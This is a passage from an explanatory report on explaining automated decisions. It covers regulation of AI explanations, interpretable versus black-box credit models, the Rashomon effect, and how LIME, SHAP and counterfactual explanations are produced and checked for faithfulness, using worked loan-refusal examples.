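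The AI Office also supervises most AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Since the 2026 amendment, it can order these companies to provide "explanations relating to" their systems and fine them if they refuse. This power helps the regulator find out what a company knows, but the company's users and the people affected by its systems cannot use it to demand explanations themselves. The Hamburg agency's tool runs on another company's model, so a national authority would supervise the tool instead.

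### Developers in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of Article 53 that specifically requires makers of general-purpose models to document them for an AI regulator, give information to companies that build on them or publish a summary of the training content. The government's AI Security Institute tests some advanced models, but by agreement with their makers. Data protection law requires makers that train on personal data to tell people how they use that data, but not to give a general account of the model's behaviour.

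If the agency were in Leeds, it would depend on its contract for information about the model. As with high-risk systems, it could ask for the maker's EU documents, because the Act (as reproduced by Osborne Clarke) applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

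## Choosing a model: interpretable from the start, or explained afterwards

A bank that scores applications with a points table can tell Lena why it refused her by adding up her points. A bank that uses an ensemble of trees needs a separate method to produce an explanation and a way to check that the explanation is true. The choice of model is therefore the developer's first technical decision about explanation, and it depends largely on how much accuracy the developer would lose by using a readable model.

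### Models that people can read directly

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that its workings serve as the explanation. The interpretable models that developers mainly use for tabular data are points tables, short decision trees and additive models.

An algorithm, rather than a committee, can create a points table. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) shows one that an algorithm derived from criminal records. Its five lines include one point for at least two prior arrests and minus one for release at the age of 40 or over. The total runs from −1 to 4, which corresponds to a risk of rearrest between 11.9% and 95.3%.

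With a short decision tree, the reason for a result is the path that led to it. If a bank's tree refuses Lena after asking only about settled defaults and recent moves, those two answers are the whole reason. To keep such models short, an algorithm can look for the one that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where the size is, for example, the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to remove at least one percentage point of errors to earn its place.

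An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds of default = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here *b* is a starting value, each *x* is a fact about the applicant, and each *f* is a curve the developer can plot. The log-odds are the logarithm of risk / (1 − risk). Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%, and zero on each curve represents an average applicant. Lena's log-odds start at −3.0. The curve for time since a settled default adds 0.9 at 14 months, the curve for time at the current address adds 0.4 at eight months, and the other curves together subtract 0.2. Her total of −1.9 corresponds to a risk of 13%, so the bank refuses her. With an average payment record, her risk would be about 6%. The bank can give her both figures exactly as the model computed them.

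The curves can have complicated shapes. *FlagGAM* (2026) lists several current types of these models, including explainable boosting machines, which build each curve from many small trees, and neural additive models, which use a separate neural network for each curve. Many of these models also include terms for pairs of inputs. A pair term could represent the 20 points that Lena's ensemble deducted for the combination of a settled default and a recent move, and the bank could then tell her about that deduction.

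Any of these forms becomes unreadable if it grows large enough. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once, so a points table with 200 lines would not help Lena much.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. One of her premises is that a post-hoc explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the black box in every case, it would be an equally good model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and Lena can't tell which group she is in.

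Even an explanation that always matches the model's output may name the wrong factors. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a simple model built to explain it could imitate its predictions fairly well by using race, which the original model never used.

Rudin's other main premise is that black boxes are often no more accurate when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped researchers find and correct faults in the data, which improved performance much more. Complicated models are also more prone to human error. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by American courts, needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype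 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age, sex and prior offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. That comparison is weak evidence about modern machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand.

The premise about faithfulness is strongest against explanations that approximate the whole model. A counterfactual explanation covers only one applicant and can be exactly true, although it may leave out other facts that mattered. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximations can improve users' practical understanding of a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. That may be enough for a doctor who can also examine the patient, but it is less help to an applicant who is entitled to know what the bank actually applied to her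 data.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The AI Act contains neither rule, but it does require providers to document the reasons for their design choices, and measuring a black box against interpretable models would strengthen those reasons.

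### The case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex London takes the opposite view, using medicine as his main example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. By contrast, surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials proved the theory false. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, they should trust careful tests over explanations. He argues that regulators should limit each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. He also warns that a less accurate model that people can read may leave more diseases undiagnosed.

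The two sides draw different lessons from one well-known case. A model for pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers who studied it preferred a more transparent model that let them see and correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the rating was accurate as a forecast of deaths under normal care, and wrong only as a guide to who needed care. On this view, the remedy is to test a model for the exact decision it will inform. But someone has to suspect the problem before designing that test, and seeing how the model treats asthma can help them notice it.

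*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers have to take this preference into account, since an accurate system can't save lives if doctors ignore it. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

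London's argument is weaker for loans. A hospital can usually find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fully test its refusals, which are the decisions people are most likely to contest. And while a patient benefits from a correct diagnosis even if nobody can explain it, Lena needs the reasons for her decision to find out whether an entry in her file is wrong.

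### What readable models cost in accuracy

In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for credit secured on homes and challenged researchers to build a black-box model and explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University submitted an interpretable model instead and won an award. The same data are now part of a much larger comparison.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. Its additive model was an explainable boosting machine, which can include pair terms. For yes-or-no outcomes, it measured accuracy by how well a model ranks people. A score of 0.799 on the FICO data means that, in 79.9% of pairs made up of one borrower who got into difficulties and one who did not, the model gives the first a higher risk. Guessing would score 0.5. The table shows results after tuning. For boosted trees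 and neural models, it shows the best result from several programs, which slightly favours those two kinds of model.

| Dataset | Additive model | Boosted trees | Neural models | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit (10,459 people) | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| Give Me Some Credit (150,000) | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.841 |
| Credit card defaults (30,000) | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.745 |
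| German credit (1,000) | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Use of in-car coupons (12,684) | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.735 |

The additive model is at most 0.004 behind the best alternative on the three larger credit datasets. The gap of 0.009 on the German data is well within the margin of error for so few people. These results support Rudin's premise for credit, at least if the interpretable model is a modern additive one. The plain linear model does noticeably worse on credit card defaults, although preparing the inputs better, such as by grouping ages or months into bands, might have helped.

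The coupon data show that the premise doesn't always hold. For house prices in Miami, the additive model's typical error was 25% larger than that of CatBoost, a boosted-tree program. Across all 51 datasets, Erickson and colleagues' ratings imply that LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, would beat the additive model about 80% of the time. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of several inputs, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

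Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This fits the *TabArena* results if "strict" is taken literally, since an interpretable model loses almost no accuracy on some datasets and a good deal on others.

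A bank should be careful about relying on either set of averages. *TabArena* includes only data that researchers can fairly split at random, while a lender has to use last year's borrowers to predict how next year's will behave. *TabArena*'s top scores also come from averaging several models. A bank that did this with additive models would need to merge their curves into one set before showing them to anyone. The bank should measure the gap in performance on its own task. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, then trying additive models and then more complex ones, and comparing performance at each stage.

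### Many good models, different reasons

The small gaps in the table matter because, when very different models predict almost equally well, Lena may get different reasons for the same refusal depending on which one is used. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) traces this observation to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 named it after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. Researchers call the group of near-best models the Rashomon set. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) defines it as every model of a chosen type whose average error on the data is within a small margin ε of the best one's.

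Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Of the 80 who had both a settled default and a recent move, 48 failed to repay. Another 20 had only the default and 20 had only the move, and ten in each group failed to repay. Of the remaining 880, 40 failed to repay. A rule makes ten mistakes on each group of 20 whether it accepts or refuses that group, so the following four rules all make 92 mistakes.

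| The bank refuses people with | Mistakes | Why it refuses Lena | Someone with only a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| a settled default | 92 | The phone bill | Refused |
| a recent move | 92 | The move | Accepted |
| both | 92 | The combination | Accepted |
| either | 92 | Each is enough by itself | Refused |

All four refuse Lena, and the bank has no basis in the data for preferring one reason to another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) attributes the effect to information lost in learning, which leaves gaps that several explanations can fill. Real models have many more inputs, so they can differ in many more ways. Choosing a readable model does not avoid the problem. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that equally accurate additive models can contradict each other, and that those using very few inputs can be unfair to rare groups.

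A refusal can therefore have a definite reason under the rule the bank used, and EU data protection law requires the bank to explain what it applied. But the bank should not tell Lena that her phone bill makes her a bad risk as if that were a fact about her. Another lender with an equally good model might refuse her because of the move, and her own bank's reason might change when it next retrains its model.

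Researchers disagree about whether this makes the decision arbitrary. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) argues that a model is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purpose, and that every model in the Rashomon set serves it, though relying on a single one may be unfair for other reasons. This argument is more useful to the bank than to the person with only a default, whose loan depends on which of four equally good rules the bank happened to pick.

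When many models are equally accurate, developers can look for one that is readable or discriminates less. *VAR* (2025) reports that algorithms can now list all such models, known as the Rashomon set, for decision trees and additive models. A developer could then check whether payment history matters in nearly all of these models or only in the one it chose.

### Text, images and speech

These options depend on inputs that mean something by themselves. A curve for "months since a settled default" is useful, but a curve for the brightness of one pixel, a fragment of recorded speech or the fortieth word of a letter is not, because the effect of each depends on what surrounds it. The word "late", for example, counts against Lena in "the rent was late" but for her in "never late". Rudin maintains that developers can make image models interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy, for example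 by having them compare a new case with known ones. But a person cannot follow such a model's whole calculation as they could with a points table, and no points table can summarise a complaint or draft a letter.

For decisions based on documents, a developer can use a complex model to extract facts and a simple model to decide. Lena's bank could have a language model read a year of her statements and fill in 12 fields, such as her monthly rent and the number of months her account was overdrawn. A points table would then turn the fields into a score. The bank could show Lena the fields and the points, and she could check each field against her statements. If the model had counted a refund as income, she could point to the refund on her statement. The Hamburg recruitment agency could do the same with CVs. If no field recorded gaps for parental leave, they would not directly lower a candidate's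 score.

This explains how the facts led to the decision, but not how the model extracted those facts. If the model gets each of the 12 fields right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, more than one application in five will contain a mistake. The developer can measure the error rate by having people fill in the same fields for a sample of applications. It should do this separately for different groups, since the model may make more mistakes on foreign payslips or unusual CVs. The design also discards any information the fields don't capture, so it may predict less well than a model that rates the statements directly.

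This approach works best when each field has a right answer that a person can look up. If a field were "financial responsibility, from 0 to 10", the language model would in effect make the decision when it filled in the number, and the points table would show only that a low number led to a refusal.

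## Producing an explanation of one prediction

To explain a prediction from a tree ensemble or a neural network, a bank needs a post-hoc method, which usually runs the model on altered versions of the application and compares the scores. For tabular data, developers mostly use LIME, SHAP or counterfactual search. These methods address different questions, so a bank can get several correct explanations of the same refusal that give different reasons.

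### Two weaknesses and four scores

Suppose Lena's bank also offers a credit card. An ensemble model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 65. Jonas earns €1,800 a month and has a one-year credit history. He scores 40, so the bank refuses him. An otherwise identical applicant with €2,300 a month and a three-year history would score 80. The bank also runs the model on two more cases, one where only Jonas's income changes to €2,300 and one where only his credit history changes to three years.

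| | Three-year history | One-year history |
|---|---|---|
| €2,300 a month | 80 | 70 |
| €1,800 a month | 70 | 40 |

A low income alone lowers the score by 10 points, and so does a short history, but together they lower it by 40. The extra 20 points come from the combination, and as with Lena's default and her move, the model contains no rule for dividing them between the two factors. Jonas would get the card with either a higher income or a longer history.

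### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It estimates how the score responds to changes in one particular application, in four steps:

1. Treat each fact about the applicant as a switch, which is on if he keeps his own value and off if a substitute replaces it.
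2. Turn off random selections of switches and run the complex model on each altered application.
3. Give each altered application a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with at most *K* factors to the weighted results and report its coefficients.

The fitted model *g* is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where *f(z)* is the complex model's score for altered application *z*, *D* is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

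Jonas has only two switches, so the bank can use all four applications. If they all count equally, the best linear model gives the original application 45 points and adds 20 for a higher income and 20 for a longer history. Every score is off by five points: 45 instead of 40 for the original, 65 instead of 70 with either improvement, and 85 instead of 80 with both. If each change cuts an application's weight to a quarter, the model gives each improvement 26 points. If each change cuts the weight to a hundredth, it gives almost 30, which is what Jonas would gain from one improvement.

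The bank has to choose the width by hand, and nothing in the data shows which width is right. It also has to choose the substitute values and *K*. With *K* set to 1, LIME would list only income or only history, although they matter equally. With many inputs, a second run may also produce different numbers because the selections are random.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the complex model behaves very irregularly even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear model. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered cases and showing it to the user. For Jonas, the bank could report the five-point error.

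Even a rough approximation can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

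The time an explanation takes depends mainly on how many times the method has to run the complex model. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered cases. For a large image network, it took about ten minutes.

### SHAP: dividing the difference from a reference

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides the gap between an applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members. The share of input *i* is

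φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group *S* of the *n* inputs that doesn't include *i*. *v(S)* is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have reference values. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the change in the score when input *i* switches to the applicant's value, averaged over all orders.

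Jonas's income and history can replace the reference applicant's in two orders. Switching income first lowers the score by 10 points, from 80 to 70, and switching history then lowers it by 30, to 40. In the other order, history lowers the score by 10 and income by 30. Each factor's average effect is −20, and 80 − 20 − 20 gives Jonas's score of 40.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the developer has defined *v*, this is the only way to give each input a number that satisfies three conditions:

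- *Local accuracy*: the numbers add up to the difference between the reference score and the actual score.
- *Missingness*: an input that is absent gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, the input's number does not fall.

None of these conditions guarantees that the number predicts what would happen if the input changed. If the bank tells Jonas that his low income lowered his score by 20 points, he may add 20 to 40 and conclude that a better-paid job would still leave him five points short. The model would in fact give him 70, and the bank would approve him. The −20 is the average of a 10-point drop and a 30-point drop, and because his history is short, a higher income would raise his score by the full 30.

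Günther and colleagues show that SHAP values reliably indicate the effect of changing one input only if the model is additive and has no terms for combinations of inputs. In one of their medical examples, the SHAP values of similar patients suggest that predicted heart disease risk rises with age. But when they raised one patient's age and kept the other inputs the same, the predicted risk fell.

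Lundberg and Lee say that LIME chooses its weights heuristically. They derive weights that make LIME's linear model produce Shapley values, and call this method Kernel SHAP. These weights are infinite for the original application and the reference, so the linear model must match the AI system's output on both exactly. For Jonas, the linear model is correct at 40 and 80 and wrong only in the middle cases, where it gives 60 instead of 70.

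### Choosing the reference

The choice of reference applicant can affect the explanation more than the mathematics does. Suppose the bank has records of 100 past applicants. Thirty had both of Jonas's weaknesses, a low income and a short history. Ten had only a low income, ten had only a short history and 50 had neither. The table shows his SHAP values for several references.

| Jonas compared with | Starting score | Income | History |
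|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither weakness | 80 | −20 | −20 |
| Someone who also has a short history | 70 | −30 | 0 |
| Someone who also has a low income | 70 | 0 | −30 |
| All 100 past applicants, averaged | 66 | −13 | −13 |

Every row adds up to 40, and the decision is the same in each. In the second row, history gets zero because Jonas and the reference applicant have the same history. The bank could then use that calculation to attribute the refusal to income alone. Comparing Jonas only with people the bank approved would still not produce a single explanation, because the model approves the reference applicant in each of the first three rows.

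The bank must also decide how to fill in the inputs it treats as missing. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several versions of SHAP that do this differently. *Baseline SHAP* takes the missing values from one reference case, as in the first three rows. *Interventional SHAP* averages over many reference cases, as in the last row. *Conditional SHAP* draws only on people who match the applicant on the inputs that are not treated as missing.

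Conditional SHAP can give points to something the model ignores. If young people usually have short histories, learning that Jonas is 22 lowers his expected score even if the model never uses age. A bank that has to explain what it actually applied to his data would be safer with one of the other two.

Tree models can also be explained with *path-dependent SHAP*, which fills in missing inputs using the number of training cases that went down each branch. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes it as the most widely used version for tree ensembles, but notes that it can explain equivalent trees differently. Suppose two trees give every applicant the same score, but one checks income first and the other checks history first. If the 100 past applicants are the training data, Jonas gets −18.25 for income and −7.75 for history with the first tree, and the reverse with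 the second. The main reason in his letter would then depend on which input the tree checks first, even though that doesn't affect anyone's score.

### When exact SHAP values are affordable

With *n* inputs, there are 2ⁿ groups to consider. A score with 12 inputs, like SCHUFA's new one, has 4,096. Explaining one score using 1,000 reference applicants would take about four million model runs. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion groups, and with 250, roughly the number of attributes SCHUFA used before, more than 10⁷⁵.

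Some models have shortcuts for computing SHAP values. For a linear model with coefficients *w*, if the inputs are treated as independent, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the input and its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). In a decision tree, each prediction depends only on the inputs along one path, so a program can work through the paths instead of the groups of inputs.

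Marzouk and colleagues worked out which combinations of model and SHAP method can be computed efficiently. Exact baseline and interventional values are feasible for single trees and for ensembles that add up their trees' numbers, as credit-scoring ensembles usually do. If the trees vote and only the winning answer counts, the problem is intractable, meaning that no efficient general method is known and probably none exists. The same is true of neural networks, even with a single reference case. Conditional SHAP based on a real dataset is intractable even for one tree. A bank with an ensemble should therefore use SHAP to explain the score, not the answer "refused", and state the cut-off separately.

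Where shortcuts for calculating SHAP values exist, they are now very fast. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) calculated the values for three million cases with 127 inputs, using five million reference cases, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. Speed is therefore a weak reason for a bank to use the path-dependent version instead of comparing applicants with a reference group it has chosen and can describe.

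For a neural network, the bank would normally have to estimate the values from a sample of the groups. Marzouk and colleagues note that common approximations such as Kernel SHAP have no formal guarantees. The bank can at least repeat the calculation with more samples and check whether the order of the factors changes.

### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. Their method looks for an altered application *x′* that minimises

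λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the original application, *y′* is the target score and *d* measures how much the application has changed. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises changes to the application. The method increases λ, the weight on the first term, until the score is close enough to the target.

For *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD):

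d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance between people's values and the middle value, so dividing by it makes euros and years comparable. If the MAD is €400 for income and four years for credit history, another €500 a month counts as a change of 1.25, and another two years of history as 0.5. With a target of 65, leaving Jonas's application unchanged gives a loss of 625λ, and adding the two years of history gives 25λ + 0.5. Once λ exceeds about 0.0008, the longer history gives the lower loss, so the search selects it over no change.

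If the bank's customers had more similar histories, with a MAD of one year, the two extra years would count as a distance of 2 and the search would return the income change instead. Both counterfactuals are true either way, and the distance determines only which one Jonas hears about first. It doesn't measure how hard each change would be for him. He might find a better-paid job next month, but he can't get a three-year history in less than two years.

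Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades to show how much this choice matters. They searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With a simple squared distance, the search changed one student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, which is impossible. With the MAD-weighted distance, it left that grade average unchanged and lowered the student's entrance exam score from 48 to 32.4.

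In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the result depends on.

The developer also has to decide which inputs the search may change. If the purpose is to advise Jonas, it makes sense to exclude age and past defaults, since he can't change them. If the purpose is to help him find errors, excluding them could hide an incorrect entry. A bank could run the search once for each purpose and label each result with its purpose.

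The method also treats inputs as independent, although two more years of credit history would make Jonas two years older. Wachter and colleagues accept this because accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build, and because errors in a file can occur independently. This defence is good when someone is checking data, but weaker when the bank is giving advice.

For neural networks, the search can use the same optimisation programs as training, starting from several random points to find different solutions. A tree ensemble's score changes in steps, so it has no slope for these programs to follow. The bank can instead test every change within set limits. With 12 inputs, nine alternative values for each and at most two inputs changed at a time, this takes 5,454 model runs, about as many as Ribeiro and colleagues used for one LIME explanation. The bank would find every counterfactual within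 those limits and get the same list each time.

### From numbers to a refusal letter

Suppose the bank uses a LIME neighbourhood in which each change cuts the weight to a quarter, and a SHAP reference with neither weakness. The methods would lead to these sentences:

- *LIME:* "Judging by applications close to yours, your income and your short credit history each lowered your score by about 26 points."
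- *SHAP:* "You scored 40 points less than an applicant with €2,300 a month and a three-year credit history, and we attribute 20 of those points to your income and 20 to your credit history."
- *Counterfactuals:* "We would have approved your application if you had earned €2,300 a month, or if your credit history had been three years long, with everything else unchanged."

The table compares these sentences with the wording of the ICO draft and of the EU rights to an explanation, and none of them satisfies all of that wording.

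| What the bank has to explain | LIME | SHAP | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing factors (ICO draft) | Names up to *K* of them | Names them, relative to a reference | Names only those whose change would reverse the result |
| How and why (ICO draft) | Gives approximate effects, but no cut-off | Gives shares of a difference, but no cut-off | Shows what would have been enough, but not how the factors combined |
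| Procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | Describes a substitute model | Divides the points in a way the model did not | Reports the model's real behaviour, but no general principle |
| Main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Covers the factors | Covers the factors | Covers them if the list is complete |
| The system's role (Article 86) | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The counterfactual sentence has the strongest support in EU case law, because the Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this kind of information might be enough. It is also the only sentence that lets Jonas correctly work out that either improvement would have got him the card. But the bank has to give him both halves of it, for the same reason that Lena needed to hear about her default as well as her move.

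Sovrano and colleagues rank the methods differently. They read Article 86 as requiring faithful, stable and short explanations, and rate SHAP highest overall among ten methods. They give the lowest mark for stability to LIME and to DiCE, a tool that searches for counterfactuals. These marks are expert judgements, not measurements. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness are for identifying the inputs that influenced the result, which it does for Jonas, but they don't mean he can safely do arithmetic with the 20 points.

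The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, advises against overly technical accounts of algorithms and calls for clear and plain language. The bank should avoid terms such as "Shapley value", but it still has to mention the reference applicant, because "20 points" is meaningless without that comparison.

All three sentences also omit that the two weaknesses did more damage together than separately. The bank can measure this with a Shapley interaction value, which Nadel and Wettenstein define as one input's Shapley value when another input is always present minus its Shapley value when that other input is always missing. For Jonas, the short history takes away 30 points when his low income is included and 10 when it is left out, so the interaction is −20. Wettenstein and colleagues have greatly reduced the computation these values require for tree ensembles,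 so a bank can check every pair of inputs and mention the pairs that mattered.

A fuller letter could then read: "Our software scored your application at 40, and we refused it automatically because we require 65. Your income of €1,800 a month and your one-year credit history would each have cost you ten points on their own, but together they cost you 40. With either an income of €2,300 a month or a three-year credit history, you would have scored 70." A British bank would still have to add the other information in the ICO draft, such as how Jonas can challenge the decision.

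## Checking whether an explanation is true to the model

After a bank produces an explanation with LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search, it still has to check whether the explanation is faithful to the model. The bank has no list of the model's true reasons to compare the explanation with. If anyone could get those reasons directly from the model, the bank would not need a post-hoc method. But a reviewer with access to the model can test the explanation by changing the model, changing the application slightly, trying another explanation method, and altering the factors that the explanation names.

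### Does the explanation change when the model changes?

An explanation that stays the same when the model is badly damaged cannot be true to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most affected a neural network's output. They replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps.

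Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, looked quite different after the network was ruined, as did maps from a method called GradCAM. But Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced the same maps from a ruined network as from a working one. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

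Looking at the maps was a poor way to spot the problem. With a method called Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random parameters. But when the comparison took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the map's correlation with the original had fallen to zero almost immediately.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same after such training, it would reveal nothing about how the model links scans to diagnoses.

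Developers still use the first test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model built to be easier to interpret. The maps changed greatly when the model's parameters were replaced with random values, as they should.

Jonas's bank could test its explanation by shuffling the records of who repaid, retraining its ensemble and producing the explanation again. If his income and short credit history still had the same weights in the letter, the reasons would probably be coming from a template or from general beliefs about borrowers. An explanation that changed would pass the test. But passing proves much less than failing, because a program that converted the model's parameters into meaningless numbers would also pass.

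### Does it stay the same for near-identical cases?

Suppose the bank explains Jonas's score and that of someone who earns €10 more. If both score 40 but the reasons differ, something is wrong with the explanation. The reasons should differ when the scores do. For example, if the model gives 40 points at €2,299 and 70 at €2,300, the two applicants' SHAP values must differ by 30 points in total. The reviewer therefore has to check the scores before concluding that the explanation method is at fault.

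The reviewer also needs to know how much the explanation varies when it is repeated with nothing changed, since LIME and the sampled version of SHAP both rely on random selections. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) first measured this variation for an ensemble of 200 trees that predicted from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel then replaced exact ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten age bands, without retraining the model, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people again.

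LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated it. SHAP's number for age moved by more than its usual variation in all six settings, but LIME's did so in only two, because its random variation hid most of the effect. A reviewer who ran each method once would have missed this.

Depending on the setting, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP value for age while their predicted class stayed the same. A change counted as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes that repetition alone produced, so it may still be small in practice. The order of the factors hardly changed, and the top three were typically the same. A bank that lists its main reasons would therefore be safer than one that states exactly how many points each factor took off.

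Patel's result also doesn't prove that SHAP was wrong, because some of the change in its explanation was correct. In one of the three-band settings, the model received an age of 67 for everybody aged 44 or over. Patel shows mathematically that SHAP was then in effect explaining the original model's prediction for a 67-year-old.

### Do different methods agree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They were bothered by mismatches in the top factors, their order or their direction. Almost none compared the numbers, because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

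Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top *k* factors that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts a shared factor only if it has the same position in both lists. Suppose one method lists, in order, Lena's default, her move and her income, and another lists her move, her default and her instalment loans. Feature agreement is two out of three, but rank agreement is zero.

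They then compared six methods on tables, news texts and photographs. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news texts, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they rated whole patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that rated single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. In a separate online study, 86% of answers about how to settle a disagreement either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or showed that the respondent did not know how to settle it.

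More recent results for credit are similar. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used SHAP and LIME to explain an ensemble trained on 26,064 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but there were only 17 inputs, so two random lists of ten would share about six. The correlation between the two methods' rankings was 0.43, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong 18% of the time.

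Pratama and Tseng also report that the direction of income's effect was "close to a coin flip" across applicants, and treat this as a sign of instability. But SHAP should count income against low earners and in favour of high earners, so an even split could be correct.

Their most worrying result came from the last step, when a small language model turned the numbers into prose. They gave it the four main factors with their directions, along with other details of the application, and told it to describe how at least three named factors changed the risk. In the case they audited, it said three factors raised the applicant's risk when, according to the numbers, they lowered it. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and larger models may do better. Before sending the letter, the bank can easily check for this fault by comparing each factor and direction in it with the numbers.

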